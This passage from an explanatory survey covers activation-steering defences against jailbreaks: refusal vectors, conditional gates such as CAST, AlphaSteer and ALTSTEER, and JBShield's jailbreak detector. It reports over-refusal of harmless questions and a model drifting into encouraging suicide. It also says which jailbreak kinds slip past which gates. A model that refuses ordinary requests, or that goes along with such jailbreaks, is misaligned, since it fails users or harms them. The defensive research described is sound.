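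Part of the reason is that each attention head, one of several parallel units in a layer, takes a weighted average over tokens, with weights that add up to one. Cheng and colleagues added the same vector at every token, and averaging identical vectors gives the same vector, whatever the weights. Each head therefore passes on a contribution whose direction depends only on the steering vector, and the prompt can change only the contribution's size.

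Cheng and colleagues identified the words that these fixed contributions make more likely. One head in Gemma consistently promoted words close in meaning to "forbidden", whichever refusal vector they used. Others promoted words about harm, even though these difference-in-means vectors came from the template tokens, where Zhao and colleagues found refusal. A vector can evidently carry some of both, which complicates the clean split between harm and refusal. At least one head counteracted the others by removing harm-related content, so steering is not perfectly efficient.

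Much of the vector is also unnecessary. Cheng and colleagues set 85% of its numbers to zero in Gemma, 88% in Qwen and 96% in Llama and still got most of the effect, as long as they chose which numbers to zero by their influence on refusal. A sparser vector might disturb the model's other abilities less.

### Basins in activation space

Adding a vector usually produces an activation the model would never have computed by itself, yet the text stays coherent over a fair range of strengths. Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) propose in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins* that later layers pull altered activations back towards "basins", regions that produce sensible text.

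To find them, they start from an activation x and follow a circle through it in the direction u of the steering vector, taken at right angles to x:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖ (x̂ cos θ + u sin θ)

Here x̂ is x scaled to length one, and θ is the angle travelled. Every point on the circle has the same length as x. The method passes the points through several layers and measures how far apart neighbouring points end up. A basin is a region where the layers bring neighbouring points closer together. Basins are separated by barriers, where the layers push neighbouring points further apart.

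In Llama 3 8B Instruct, Finlayson and colleagues found two basins along the refusal direction near many of the activations they plotted. One held activations from a helpful answer, and the other held activations from a refusal. They then asked the model why the sky is blue and steered only the first token position of the answer, far enough to reach the refusal basin. The model refused, and activations at later tokens tended to lie in the refusal basin too, even though those positions were not steered.

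This fits the earlier evidence that safety training mostly affects the opening of an answer, and it gives some support to Borah and colleagues' choice to steer only the first few tokens. However, it is only an illustration on a single harmless question, without a refusal rate to support it. Steering at one position also needed a higher strength than steering at every position.

The basins suggest choosing α separately for each activation, so that steering moves it to the bottom of the neighbouring basin and no further. Finlayson and colleagues tested this on steering from English to Chinese instead of on refusal, because the script of a single token shows whether the steering worked. On web text, the most likely next token was Chinese 74.8% of the time with a carefully tuned fixed strength and 77.9% with the basin method. On Wikipedia text the gain was only one percentage point. The improvement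 is modest, but the method needs almost no tuning. For refusal, it would at best determine how far to push, because a harmless request can also cross the barrier, as the sky question shows.

### The case against relying on linearity

In November 2026, Hewitt looked for vectors that violate two assumptions behind much of this work: that adding more of a vector gives more of the same concept, and that adding two vectors gives both concepts. Using gradient descent, he found a single vector that steers a model towards four different tasks, including writing with negative sentiment, at four different strengths. He also found pairs of vectors that each steer towards their own task but, when summed, steer towards an unrelated third.

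If refusal vectors behaved like this, a defender could test one at α = 1 and get quite different behavior at α = 2. Combining a refusal vector with a politeness vector might produce neither refusal nor politeness.

Hewitt anticipates the objection that he built his vectors to behave oddly, whereas a difference in means reflects how the model represents real text. He replies that averages in a space of thousands of dimensions are odd objects too and that trained vectors steer better, so he sees no reason to call a difference in means more natural. Cheng and colleagues' results lend him some support, since trained refusal vectors and the difference in means acted through nearly the same connections. But each of their trained vectors had only one purpose, so the results are weak evidence about a vector optimised to do four things at once.

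The better reply to Hewitt comes from how refusal vectors behave in practice. Joad and colleagues found that increasing the steering strength produced more refusal, with no sign of a switch to another behaviour. Taimeskhanov and colleagues saw a similar pattern with other concepts, until high strengths damaged the text. Hewitt grants that additive steering and linear probes work well, and that some directions may be truly linear. He has shown that some vectors break the rules, but he has not shown that the vectors defenders use are among them.

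That supports treating linearity as an approximation within the tested range, but it doesn't show that a working vector reveals how the model represents refusal. *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) argues that large families of different vectors produce indistinguishable behaviour, so behaviour alone cannot identify the "true" one. The cones of refusal directions support the same conclusion. Hewitt advises relying less on intuition and more on strong evaluations. For a defender, that means testing a vector at the strength and in the combination that the running system will use.

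### Models that reason before they answer

All of this concerns models that start their answer right after the prompt. Reasoning models first write a chain of thought, which can be many paragraphs long and may include a discussion of whether to help. Their answer then depends on that text as well as on the prompt.

Yang, Meier and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond a Single Direction*, studied how written reasoning affects steering in an 8-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek. When they kept the reasoning the unsteered model had written, a direction computed from the prompt controlled refusal less fully than it does in ordinary chat models. The reasoning partly determined whether the model refused, and it partly counteracted the change in activations. When the model wrote new reasoning during steering, that reasoning shifted toward the response the steering favored, and some of the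 effect remained in the text after steering stopped.

This could help or hinder a defender. Reasoning that already leans towards refusal offers some protection against tampering with the activations. But reasoning that has moved towards helping might counteract a vector that Yang and colleagues' results would otherwise suggest is reliable, so it may be necessary to steer while the model is still reasoning. Their experiments only weakened refusal, and only in one model, so they don't show how well steering strengthens it. They also did not establish which reasoning steps, if any, caused the final decision.

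Reasoning models also make refusals harder to count. Yang and colleagues labelled 50 answers by hand and found that a search for stock phrases detected 36% of the refusals, while a safety classifier detected 84%. A study that counts refusals by searching for stock phrases could therefore miss most of the refusals that steering produces in such a model.

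## Steering only when a request looks harmful

Conditional steering first checks the model's activations, then adds the refusal vector only, or mainly, when they indicate a harmful request. Zhao and colleagues' results suggest that this can work, because a model often represents a request as harmful even when it answers it.

The gate turns steering on when a request looks harmful. If it does this for a harmless request, the model refuses needlessly or gives a worse answer. If it misses a harmful request, the model responds as it would without steering.

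### An if-then rule

Lee, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Programming Refusal with Conditional Activation Steering*, introduced a gate that works like an if-then rule. Their method, CAST, appeared at the ICLR conference in 2025. It uses one vector to test the request and another to change the answer:

h' = h + f · α · v, where f = 1 if sim(h, proj_c h) > θ, and f = 0 otherwise

Here v is a refusal vector, c is the condition vector and θ is a threshold. The projection proj_c h is the part of h along c, and sim is cosine similarity. For example, if h = (3, 4) and c = (1, 0), the part of h along c is (3, 0), and its cosine similarity with h is 0.6. The software then adds αv at every later step of the answer if θ is 0.5, but not if θ is 0.7.

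The two vectors come from different data. For the condition vector, Lee and colleagues generated 4,050 harmful prompts in 45 categories, paired each with a random harmless instruction from Alpaca, and averaged the activations over all the tokens of each prompt. For the refusal vector, they combined 100 harmless instructions with 100 typical openings of refusals and of helpful answers, and recorded activations only at the openings. Because the refusals and helpful answers followed the same instructions, this vector should contain little information about harmful content, unlike a plain difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts. Each vector is the first principal component of its centred activations, the direction along which those activations vary most.

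A search then tests many layers and thresholds for the condition and keeps the combination that best balances missed harmful prompts against false alarms. At some layers harmful prompts score lower than harmless ones, so the search also tests steering when the score is below the threshold instead of above it. Lee and colleagues chose the layers and strength for the refusal vector by hand. They could repeat most of their experiments within an hour.

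They tested seven models on 450 new harmful prompts and 500 new harmless ones, and gave exact figures for three:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5 Chat | 45.8% → 90.7% | 0% → 2.2% |
| OLMo SFT | 53.1% → 86.2% | 5.2% → 6.0% |
| Hermes 2 Pro | 19.3% → 83.3% | 1.0% → 2.4% |

Without steering, Llama 3.1 8B, which had much more safety training, refused 76.2% of the harmful prompts and 2.0% of the harmless ones. With CAST, three weakly protected models refused more of the harmful prompts than that, with few added refusals of harmless ones. But the test was easy for a gate, because the harmful prompts were plainly worded, with no jailbreaks, and the harmless ones came from Alpaca, which also supplied the harmless examples used to set the threshold.

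The rule format is practical because operators can combine conditions. For example, one rule might make the model refuse any request about hate speech or legal advice. Reversing the comparison makes the model refuse everything except one topic, which would suit a health assistant. Models restricted in this way also refused topics missing from the training data, such as gambling and financial advice. The restriction worked best when the permitted topic differed clearly from the others, and it was more effective for hate speech than for legal opinions.

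### Arithmetic on the wrong side of the threshold

CAST performed very badly when other researchers tested it on school mathematics. Sheng and colleagues applied it to Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B, and none of them solved a single GSM8K problem, although the unsteered models solved between 79% and 96%. Kwon, Lim and colleagues (2026), in *ALTSTEER*, got almost the same result with their own setup, with Llama falling from 74.6% to 0.4% and Qwen from 82.9% to 1.1%. Both teams were promoting rival methods and had little reason to tune CAST generously, but a mistake in one implementation is unlikely to explain a failure that both teams found.

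Sheng and colleagues traced the failure in Llama to the gate. Their plot of the similarity scores showed that most of the mathematics problems fell on the harmful side of the threshold, so the rule added the refusal vector to them.

The formula suggests a reason. The cosine similarity between h and its projection onto c is the absolute value of the cosine between h and c, so in the small example above, (−3, 4) scores 0.6 just as (3, 4) does. A low score therefore means only that the activation is nearly at right angles to c. For Hermes 2 Pro, the search chose a rule that fires when the score is below 0.048, and nearly every random direction in that model's 4,096-dimensional space would meet this condition. Real activations are not random, but such a rule risks treating anything unfamiliar as harmful. The threshold separated harmful prompts from Alpaca instructions, but the search did not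 require it to handle algebra.

### A matrix that ignores harmless activations

AlphaSteer, the method Sheng and colleagues proposed, has no threshold. It replaces the fixed vector with the output of a matrix Δ, so that the steering depends on the activation:

h' = h + αΔh

The matrix should map harmless activations to zero and harmful ones to the refusal vector r. Suppose harmless requests produce the activations (1, 0) and (2, 0), and a harmful request produces (1, 1).

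1. Δ must send (1, 0) to zero. It then also sends (2, 0) to zero, because doubling the input of a matrix doubles its output.
2. Δ must send (1, 1) to r. Since (1, 1) = (1, 0) + (0, 1), and Δ sends (1, 0) to zero, it must send (0, 1) to r.
3. Any activation (x, y) equals x(1, 0) + y(0, 1), so Δ sends it to y·r.

Harmless activations vary only in the first number, and the steering strength depends only on the second. Steering therefore adds 0.8r to a disguised harmful request at (5, 0.8) and nothing to a harmless one at (7, 0).

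The toy case also shows the method's weak points. A harmless request of an unfamiliar kind, say at (1, 0.6), gets more than half of the refusal vector, while a harmful request at (4, 0) gets none. A harmful request at (1, −1) would get −r, which pushes away from refusal, because a matrix that sends (0, 1) to r must send (0, −1) to −r.

In a real model, Sheng and colleagues find the unused directions from about 14,000 harmless prompts. They put the activations side by side as the columns of a matrix H_b, compute H_b H_bᵀ and break the result into its eigenvectors. The eigenvalue of each eigenvector measures how far harmless activations spread along it. In the toy case,

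H_b H_bᵀ = [5 0; 0 0]

so the spread is 5 along (1, 0) and zero along (0, 1). The directions with no spread form the null space. A projection matrix P keeps the part of an activation that lies in the null space and erases the rest. Setting Δ = MP, for some matrix M, then guarantees that harmless activations give zero. What remains is to choose M so that harmful activations give r, which is a least-squares problem:

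minimise ‖MPH_m − R‖² + γ‖MP‖²

The columns of H_m are the activations of about 2,000 harmful prompts, every column of R is a copy of r, and γ penalises large entries so that the matrix does not fit the examples too closely. In the toy case, the penalty shortens the output for the harmful request from r to r/(1 + γ). This problem has an exact solution, which took 90 seconds to compute for Llama, compared with 20 minutes to fine-tune the model to refuse on the same amount of data.

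The guarantee is only approximate in practice because the eigenvalues approach zero without a clean break. Sheng and colleagues treat the smallest 60% as zero. Raising that share blocks more jailbreaks but can reduce performance on harmless tasks. At 10%, Llama withstood 82% of jailbreak attempts and kept its GSM8K score of 81%, while at 99% it withstood 99% of attempts but its GSM8K score fell to 33%.

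The results for Qwen 2.5 7B show how much the selective matrix gains over the other methods in the same experiment:

| | Unsteered | Plain refusal vector | CAST | AlphaSteer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jailbreak attempts withstood | 20.6% | 100% | 67.3% | 97.3% |
| Harmless XSTest questions answered | 97.2% | 71.6% | 93.6% | 95.6% |
| GSM8K problems solved | 96% | 1% | 0% | 95% |
| Competition problems (MATH) solved | 67% | 2% | 0% | 65% |

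With AlphaSteer, Llama and Gemma also withstood more than 90% of the attempts and kept their mathematics scores. AlphaSteer's weakest result was on Llama, which withstood only 63% of the requests written in a cipher.

AlphaSteer's strong results on mathematics do not depend much on the 900 mathematics problems among its harmless prompts. When Sheng and colleagues removed those problems and repeated the test, Llama still solved 84% of GSM8K, while Gemma fell from 79% to 78% and Qwen from 95% to 91%. The other harmless prompts already covered most of the activation directions involved in mathematics. The method does need many harmless prompts, though. With a few thousand or fewer, the steered model did worse on ordinary tasks, because more of its activations during testing lay outside the directions marked as harmless.

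Replacing the least-squares matrix with a small neural network gave similar protection, but Llama answered 63.6% of the harmless XSTest questions, down from 91.2%. Sheng and colleagues suspect that overfitting caused the drop.

AlphaSteer's protection can depend sharply on the steering strength, α. Against one family of jailbreaks, which scrambles the characters of a request, Llama withstood 2% of attempts at α = 0.4, 49% at 0.45 and 99% at 0.5.

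Sheng and colleagues also let an attacker with full access to the steered model optimise its prompts against the defence for 200 steps. Llama withstood 95.5% of these attacks with AlphaSteer, 79.5% with the plain vector and 57.5% with no steering. This is encouraging but modest evidence, because an attack that usually fails even without steering is not severe. They have not tested the method on reasoning models or on models with more than 9 billion parameters.

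### Refusing and then offering an alternative

Kwon and colleagues' own method, ALTSTEER, came out in August 2026. Its gate compares the activation at the last token of the prompt with the refusal vector at every layer and averages the cosine similarities:

s = (1/L) · Σ cos(h_l, r_l)

The software steers if s is above zero. Averaging makes the decision less dependent on any one layer, and using zero as the threshold avoids having to search for one. Kwon and colleagues computed r from harmful prompts only, to separate refusal from harmfulness. They subtracted the average activation for the prompts the model answered from the average for those it refused.

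ALTSTEER's gate separated harmful requests from harmless ones more cleanly than two other gates, CAST and Latent Guard, on data that had not been used to build any of the three. The harmful requests came from AdvBench and JailbreakBench, and the harmless ones were mathematics problems. CAST fired on many of the mathematics problems, while Latent Guard, which Zhao and colleagues built from the harm signal, missed many of the harmful requests. A gate that works well on one kind of text can evidently fail on another.

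ALTSTEER's gate also misses many harmful prompts. It caught 76.5% of them in Llama 3.1 8B and 80.6% in Qwen 2.5 7B. Of the prompts it flagged, 95.9% and 98.9%, respectively, were harmful. Kwon and colleagues preferred this setting to one that caught more harmful prompts, because most requests to a deployed model are harmless.

But the precision is that high largely because about 39% of the test prompts were harmful. The Llama figures imply that the gate fires on about 2% of harmless prompts. If only one request in 1,000 were harmful, then out of 100,000 requests the gate would steer about 77 of the 100 harmful ones and about 2,100 harmless ones. Whether this matters depends on how much steering disrupts the answers to harmless requests.

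Once the gate fires, ALTSTEER adds two vectors. One is r. The other, which Kwon and colleagues call the alternative vector, is the average activation when the model has instructions to explain its refusal and suggest something safe, minus the average when it has instructions to refuse in one bare sentence. They remove the component of this vector that lies along r, then change the two strengths as the answer grows:

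α_ref(i) = α_ref(0) · (1 − √(i/T))

α_alt(i) = α_alt(0) · (1 + √(i/T))

Here i counts the tokens written so far and T is the maximum length, 512. In Llama, the starting strengths are 1.5 for refusal and 1.0 for the alternative. By the 128th token they are 0.75 and 1.5, so the answer opens with a refusal and then moves towards an explanation or a safer suggestion. Switching abruptly from one vector to the other after the first sentence produced alternatives for 11% of the requests in one test set, compared with 96% with the gradual schedule.

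Across four sets of harmful requests, steering raised the share of Llama's answers that offered an alternative from 24.5% to 74.6%. The share of these answers that also leaked details that could help with the harmful goal rose from 8.6% to 18.0%. Together, these figures imply that answers that offered an alternative but leaked such details rose from about 2% to about 13% of all answers, not counting answers that simply complied. Qwen offered alternatives nearly 90% of the time before steering, so it had little room to improve, and its share of safe alternatives fell slightly, from 84.3% to 83.1%.

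ALTSTEER also did not make Llama refuse more often. The refusal rate dropped by about a point on three of the four test sets and stayed the same on the fourth. This follows from the design of the gate, which fires when an activation already leans towards refusal, so Llama would probably have refused most of the requests it catches anyway. ALTSTEER therefore seems more useful for improving refusals than for increasing their number.

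### Protection and its price

Kwon and colleagues tested two other conditional methods from 2025. AdaSteer varies the steering strength according to the activation's position along a harm direction and a refusal direction. SafeSwitch applies refusal steering only when a trained probe predicts unsafe behaviour. The table gives the refusal rate on BeaverTails, a broad collection of harmful prompts, and two measures of damage.

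| Model and method | Harmful requests refused | Harmless XSTest questions answered | GSM8K problems solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, unsteered | 74.9% | 93.6% | 74.6% |
| with CAST | 83.2% | 87.6% | 0.4% |
| with AdaSteer | 75.2% | 94.4% | 71.8% |
| with SafeSwitch | 88.8% | 78.8% | 73.8% |
| with ALTSTEER | 73.8% | 93.6% | 74.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, unsteered | 81.4% | 96.8% | 82.9% |
| with CAST | 86.1% | 93.2% | 1.1% |
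| with AdaSteer | 80.2% | 90.4% | 7.4% |
| with SafeSwitch | 90.2% | 74.4% | 82.1% |
| with ALTSTEER | 82.1% | 95.2% | 83.2% |

Only CAST and SafeSwitch raised refusals by more than a point. CAST destroyed the models' ability to do arithmetic. SafeSwitch preserved it but made both models refuse many innocent questions that sound dangerous, which is the over-refusal that a gate should prevent. The other methods had little effect on responses to either harmful or harmless requests, except that AdaSteer made Qwen lose its ability to do arithmetic without increasing its refusals.

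In Kwon and colleagues' tests, no gate clearly raised refusals on plainly worded requests without worsening one of these measures. The tests did not include AlphaSteer, which avoided this tradeoff in Sheng and colleagues' experiments, but those used jailbreaks, which left more room for improvement than BeaverTails does.

SCANS, which Cao, Yang and Zhao introduced in 2024, addresses over-refusal more directly. Its gate adds the refusal vector if a request looks harmful and subtracts it if the request looks harmless. Subtracting the vector can correct a model that refuses too much, but it also makes the gate's mistakes more serious. If the gate misclassifies a harmful request as harmless, the model becomes less likely to refuse it than it would be without steering.

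### Setting the strength by feedback

Control engineers face a similar problem when they keep a machine at a set speed, and their usual answer is to measure the gap and correct in proportion to it. Skifstad, Yang and Chou (2026), in *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control*, apply this idea to activations. Their method, A-LQR, sets a target β for the projection onto a direction v of length one, and adds

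u = (β − h · v) · K v

The bracket is the shortfall from the target. If the matrix K left v unchanged, the formula would set the projection to β, much as Marshall and colleagues do. Skifstad and colleagues compute K for each layer with the linear quadratic regulator, a standard tool of control theory. It estimates how a change at one layer will spread through the later ones, then balances reaching the target against keeping the change small. The calculation relies on each layer behaving roughly like a fixed matrix near typical activations. They found that this holds better in the early and late layers of Gemma 2 2B than in the middle ones.

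The method cut the share of toxic continuations in Llama 3 8B from 5.14% to 0.12%, while the next best method cut it to 0.56%. The model's score on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, did not fall. On a second test, which rewarded answers that were both truthful and informative, the method raised Qwen 2.5 14B's score from 53.2% to 76.3%, but that model's MMLU score dropped from 78.8% to 71.7%.

Skifstad and colleagues tested two safety goals, truthfulness and avoiding abuse, which operators want every answer to meet. Refusal is different because operators don't want every request refused. If the target is a typical refusal, harmless requests fall furthest short of it and so get the largest push. Steering toward refusal therefore needs a gate that controls whether steering is applied, even when feedback sets the strength.

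Activation capping adds such a condition by correcting only activations that fall below a floor. It comes from Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, who looked at a different risk from the harmful request. Chat models normally speak as a helpful assistant, but over a long conversation, or under a jailbreak that assigns them a role, they can drift into another character. Lu and colleagues had three models with 27 to 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, such as a jester or an oracle. They subtracted the average activation across the roles from the average for the model's ordinary character, which gave a direction a that they call the Assistant Axis. With a scaled to length one, capping amounts to

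h' = h + max(0, τ − h · a) · a

If the floor τ is 2, steering raises a projection of 1.5 by 0.5 and leaves one of 2.6 unchanged. The floor is the 25th percentile of the projections the researchers measured beforehand, so most ordinary activations don't change.

Lu and colleagues report that capping made harmful or bizarre answers less frequent without reducing the models' abilities, and that it helped against jailbreaks that change the model's character. In one simulated conversation with a distressed user, Llama 3.3 70B drifted into encouraging thoughts of suicide, and capping mitigated this. However, capping depends on the character the model is playing, not on the request, so a hazardous request made while the model is still in its normal character would trigger little or no correction.

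*The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) also found that capping floors calibrated in English for Qwen 3 32B do not transfer to other languages. If a language's ordinary assistant activations lie below the English floor, capping will alter acceptable answers. If they lie far above it, the model can drift a long way before capping takes effect. CAST's threshold had the same problem with mathematics.

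### When the gate misses

A harmful request that the gate misses gets no protection from steering, however good the vector is. In Sheng and colleagues' experiments, Qwen withstood 4% of one kind of jailbreak, which disguises requests as tasks such as editing a table, and CAST raised this to 100%. Against another kind, which tells the model to set ethics aside, Qwen withstood 25% both with and without CAST, as one would expect if the gate never fired.

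Misses are also unlikely to be random, because some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harm signal high. A gate based on the refusal direction, like ALTSTEER's, would therefore tend to miss the requests where steering is most needed. Kwon and colleagues' four harmful test sets consist mainly of undisguised requests, so the catch rates of 76.5% and 80.6% may overstate performance on jailbreaks. A gate based on the harm signal should catch more of these jailbreaks, but Latent Guard's misses show that this signal is not dependable either.

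When Kwon and colleagues lowered the threshold from 0 to −0.1 in Qwen, the gate caught 96.7% of harmful prompts instead of 80.6%, but by their figures it also fired on about nine in ten harmless ones. AlphaSteer reduces the problem by steering in proportion to how strongly a request is recognised as harmful. A half-recognised request therefore gets a partial push, but as the scrambled text showed, that may not be enough to produce a refusal. Another option is to check for signs of the jailbreak as well as signs of harm, as JBShield's detector does.

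## Strengthening the representation of harm and weakening that of the jailbreak

Concept enhancement strengthens the representation of a request's harm in the model's activations and relies on the model's existing training to produce the refusal. It depends on the separation between recognising harm and deciding to refuse. If a model still represents a disguised request as partly harmful, strengthening that signal might trigger the refusal it learned in training. The answers might also be better, because a model that represents the harm in a request can address it specifically, whereas a filter usually returns a fixed message.

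*JBShield* (Zhang, Zhai and colleagues, USENIX Security 2025) argues that the model still represents the harm in a jailbreak prompt, but that the prompt also activates a "jailbreak concept", which inclines the model to comply and outweighs the harm. The defence therefore strengthens the harm concept and weakens the jailbreak concept. This account is close to Zhao and colleagues' finding that some jailbreaks lower the refusal signal but leave the harm signal high.

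### Extracting the two concepts

The procedure for the harm concept, which the paper calls the toxic concept, needs 30 harmful and 30 harmless prompts:

1. Pair each harmful prompt with a randomly chosen harmless one.
2. Record the activation at the last token of every prompt, and subtract the harmless activation from the harmful one in each pair.
3. Stack the differences as the rows of a matrix and compute its singular value decomposition, which finds the directions along which the rows extend furthest. Keep the first of these, a vector v_t of length one.

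Suppose three pairs give the differences (2, 0), (2, 1) and (2, −1). They all extend by 2 along the first axis and scatter around zero along the second, so v_t = (1, 0). The average difference, (2, 0), points the same way. When the pairs agree this well, the first singular vector points in nearly the same direction as the difference in means.

Zhang and colleagues compute a separate jailbreak concept v_j for each kind of jailbreak. They follow the same steps as before, but the prompts are 30 jailbreaks of that kind and 30 plain harmful requests. For each concept, they use the layer where the two sets of activations have the lowest average cosine similarity.

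To interpret a vector, they compare it with the model's output vectors for the words in its vocabulary and list the best matches. In Mistral 7B, the harm concept matched "caution", "warning", "disclaimer" and "ethical". The jailbreak concepts often matched words of agreement such as "sure", "yes" and "understood". The concepts for jailbreaks that assign the model a role matched "character" and "persona", and those for encoded requests matched "decode".

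### Detecting a jailbreak

JBShield intervenes only if a request shows signs of both concepts. It scores a new activation h by

s_t = cos(h − μ_harmless, v_t) and s_j = cos(h − μ_harmful, v_j)

where the μ's are the average activations of the example prompts. Each score measures whether the request departs from the average in the direction of the concept. If s_t and s_j both reach their thresholds, JBShield flags the request. It sets each threshold where it best separates the examples, meaning where the share of correct alarms exceeds the share of false ones by the most.

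In the same example, suppose harmless prompts average (1, 1), harmful prompts (3, 1) and jailbreaks (3, 4), so that v_j = (0, 1). A disguised request at (2.5, 4) differs from the harmless average by (1.5, 3), which gives s_t = 0.45. It differs from the harmful average by (−0.5, 3), which gives s_j = 0.99. These scores exceed their respective thresholds of 0.4 and 0.6, so JBShield would flag the request.

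It makes sense to steer only when a prompt shows signs of both harm and a jailbreak. A plainly harmful request shows only signs of harm, and the model will probably refuse it without steering. A harmless request inside a jailbreak template should show only signs of a jailbreak, and the model should answer it.

Zhang and colleagues tested JBShield's detector on nine kinds of jailbreak and five open models. On test sets with equal numbers of jailbreaks and harmless Alpaca instructions, it classified 95% of prompts correctly on average. A simpler method, which compares a prompt's activation with the average harmful and harmless activations, had an F1 score of 0.62, against 0.94 for JBShield. F1 scores fall with both missed jailbreaks and false alarms. The detector was weakest on jailbreaks that a second language model had rewritten in natural prose, with 77% accuracy in Llama 3 8B.

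JBShield's detector rarely flags harmless requests. On OR-Bench, a set of harmless prompts that sound dangerous, it flagged 6% of prompts with Mistral 7B, 4% with Vicuna 7B and none with the other three models. In a separate test, *HE-Guardrail* (2026) counted one false alarm in 1,805 harmless prompts, compared with 33 for the classifier Llama Guard. It attributes the difference to JBShield's more permissive rule, which also lets more attacks through.

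A harmless request in a jailbreak template is the harder test for a two-part rule. Zhang and colleagues took 850 role-play jailbreaks and replaced the harmful content with harmless content. The detector wrongly flagged between 3% and 9% of these prompts in Llama 2, Llama 3 and Vicuna 7B, but 81% in Mistral 7B and Vicuna 13B. In those last two models, the harm score evidently responds to the template as well as to the harm, so the second condition adds much less than it appears to.

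The detector's accuracy also depends on the examples used to calibrate it. Most of the main figures come from calibrating JBShield on the same kind of jailbreak it is then tested on. When Zhang and colleagues instead pooled 100 hand-written jailbreaks that had worked on all five models and calibrated on 30 of them, accuracy on the rest was 79% to 88%. More examples did not always help. In Mistral, accuracy on hand-written jailbreaks fell from 90% with ten examples of each type to 81% with 50, which they attribute to overfitting.

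### Two adjustments

Once JBShield flags a request, it changes the activations at the two chosen layers:

h' = h + δ_t · v_t at the harm layer

h' = h − δ_j · v_j at the jailbreak layer

The strengths δ_t and δ_j are calculated from the examples, so they require no search. δ_t is the average projection of the harmful prompts onto v_t minus the average projection of the harmless ones. If three harmful prompts project to 2.8, 3.0 and 3.2, and three harmless ones to 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1, then δ_t = 3.0 − 1.0 = 2.0. δ_j is the average projection of the jailbreaks onto v_j minus that of the plain harmful requests, here 4 − 1 = 3. If both changes took place at one layer, the disguised request at (2.5, 4) would move to (4.5, 1), which is further along the harm direction than a typical harmful request and no longer includes the jailbreak's contribution.

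(A singular value decomposition can just as well return −v_t as v_t. This does not matter for the adjustment, since δ_t would also change sign and the product would stay the same.)

The first adjustment, "concept enhancement", is less novel than its name suggests. δ_t equals r · v_t, where r is the difference in means between the harmful and harmless prompts. If v_t points the same way as r, then δ_t · v_t is r, the plain refusal vector at α = 1. Unlike plain addition, JBShield has a gate, which limits the damage to ordinary answers. MMLU scores fell by less than two points, and the average running time on harmless prompts did not increase.

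It is unclear whether JBShield strengthens the representation of harm or that of refusal. It records activations at the last token of the prompt, where Zhao and colleagues found the refusal signal but not the harm signal. In the vocabulary lists, "caution" and "warning" from Mistral could be about harm, but the same procedure gave "Sorry", "cannot" and "I" for Llama 2, which are words that begin a refusal. A test like Zhao and colleagues' question about the cake could have distinguished harm from refusal, but Zhang and colleagues did not run one.

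### Results on five models

Without a defence, the nine kinds of jailbreak succeeded 61% of the time on average. JBShield cut this to 2% according to the paper, although the paper's detailed results average closer to 3%. SafeDecoding, the best of five rival defences, cut it to 29%. It did very well on the Vicuna models but barely helped Llama 3, while JBShield worked on all five models.

Zhang and colleagues also removed one adjustment at a time. These are attack success rates, averaged over the nine kinds of jailbreak:

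| Model | No defence | Both adjustments | Only strengthening harm | Only weakening the jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 77% | 10% | 30% | 39% |
| Vicuna 7B | 69% | 3% | 13% | 9% |
| Vicuna 13B | 64% | 0% | 17% | 2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 44% | 0% | 4% | 5% |
| Llama 3 8B | 49% | 0% | 3% | 6% |

Across the five models, the average was 13% with only the harm concept strengthened and 12% with only the jailbreak concept weakened. Either adjustment alone produces most of the effect, and which one matters more depends on the model. In Vicuna 13B, weakening the jailbreak concept was nearly enough on its own.

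The effect of each adjustment can also depend on the other. In Mistral, one kind of jailbreak, which only hints at what the user wants, succeeded every time with either adjustment alone and never with both. Another kind succeeded more often with both adjustments (36%) than with either one alone (20%). With about 50 attempts in each test, the second result could well be chance.

If concept enhancement works by triggering refusal behaviour learned in training, it should help least in models that learned little of it. The results fit this, though they cover only five models. Without a defence, Mistral gave unsafe answers to 30% of the undisguised requests from AdvBench, while no other model exceeded 7%. JBShield also left more jailbreaks working on Mistral than on any other model. On the undisguised requests, a version of JBShield that detects and strengthens only the harm concept reduced unsafe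 answers to zero in all five models.

The models are old. All date from 2023 except Llama 3 8B, which Meta released in April 2024. Later models have had more safety training, which might make strengthening the harm signal more effective but would also leave fewer jailbreaks to stop. Newer defence papers use only slightly newer models. *TERM* (November 2026) uses Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, all from 2024, and reports that the defended models withstood an average of 97.0%, 98.4% and 89.3% of jailbreak attempts respectively.

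### Concepts that read as unrelated words

Zhang and colleagues support their account of jailbreaks with another set of vectors. For each kind of jailbreak, they subtracted the activations for harmless prompts from those for jailbreak prompts and projected the difference onto the model's vocabulary. If the model still recognises the harm, warning words should appear among the resulting tokens too.

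For some kinds of jailbreak, the lists include words of caution or refusal. In Mistral, four of the nine lists contain "caution" or a closely related word, and others include "sorry" or "unfortunately". But the list for hand-written jailbreaks is "understood, received, Received, hell", and the list for jailbreaks that only hint at the request is "bekan, implement, pdata, erste". In Vicuna 7B, the list for role-play jailbreaks is "character, lista, character, multicol".

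This is partly because a jailbreak differs from an Alpaca instruction in many ways besides harm. It may be longer, in another language or written as a story, and the first singular vector captures the largest difference. For translated requests in Mistral, the best match was "translate". The vector is therefore a poor measure of whether the model recognised harm. Even when the best match is an unrelated word, the harm may lie along a smaller direction that the method discards.

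These odd lists cast more doubt on the explanation than on the defence, because JBShield strengthens the v_t that comes from plain harmful requests, not the vectors that produced these lists. In Mistral, it stopped all the jailbreaks whose list included "bekan" and "pdata".

Subtracting δ_j · v_j also assumes that the jailbreak's influence lies along one line. *Concept Concentration for Faithful Representation Intervention* argues that linear interventions cannot in general remove a harmful concept cleanly, because the boundary between harmful and harmless activations may not be straight. It proposes retraining the model on examples in which the model identifies any unsafe concept before deciding how to respond. This simplifies the boundary and makes linear methods work better.

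### Attackers who know the defence

A defence with fixed vectors and thresholds presents a fixed target. Zhang and colleagues therefore tested JBShield against three attacks designed to get past it, with 50 prompts for each model. The average success rates were 3.6%, 4.0% and 0.4%. (The text of the paper gives 0.4% for the first, which does not match its own table. One model, Vicuna 7B, accounts for the whole of that average, at 18%.)

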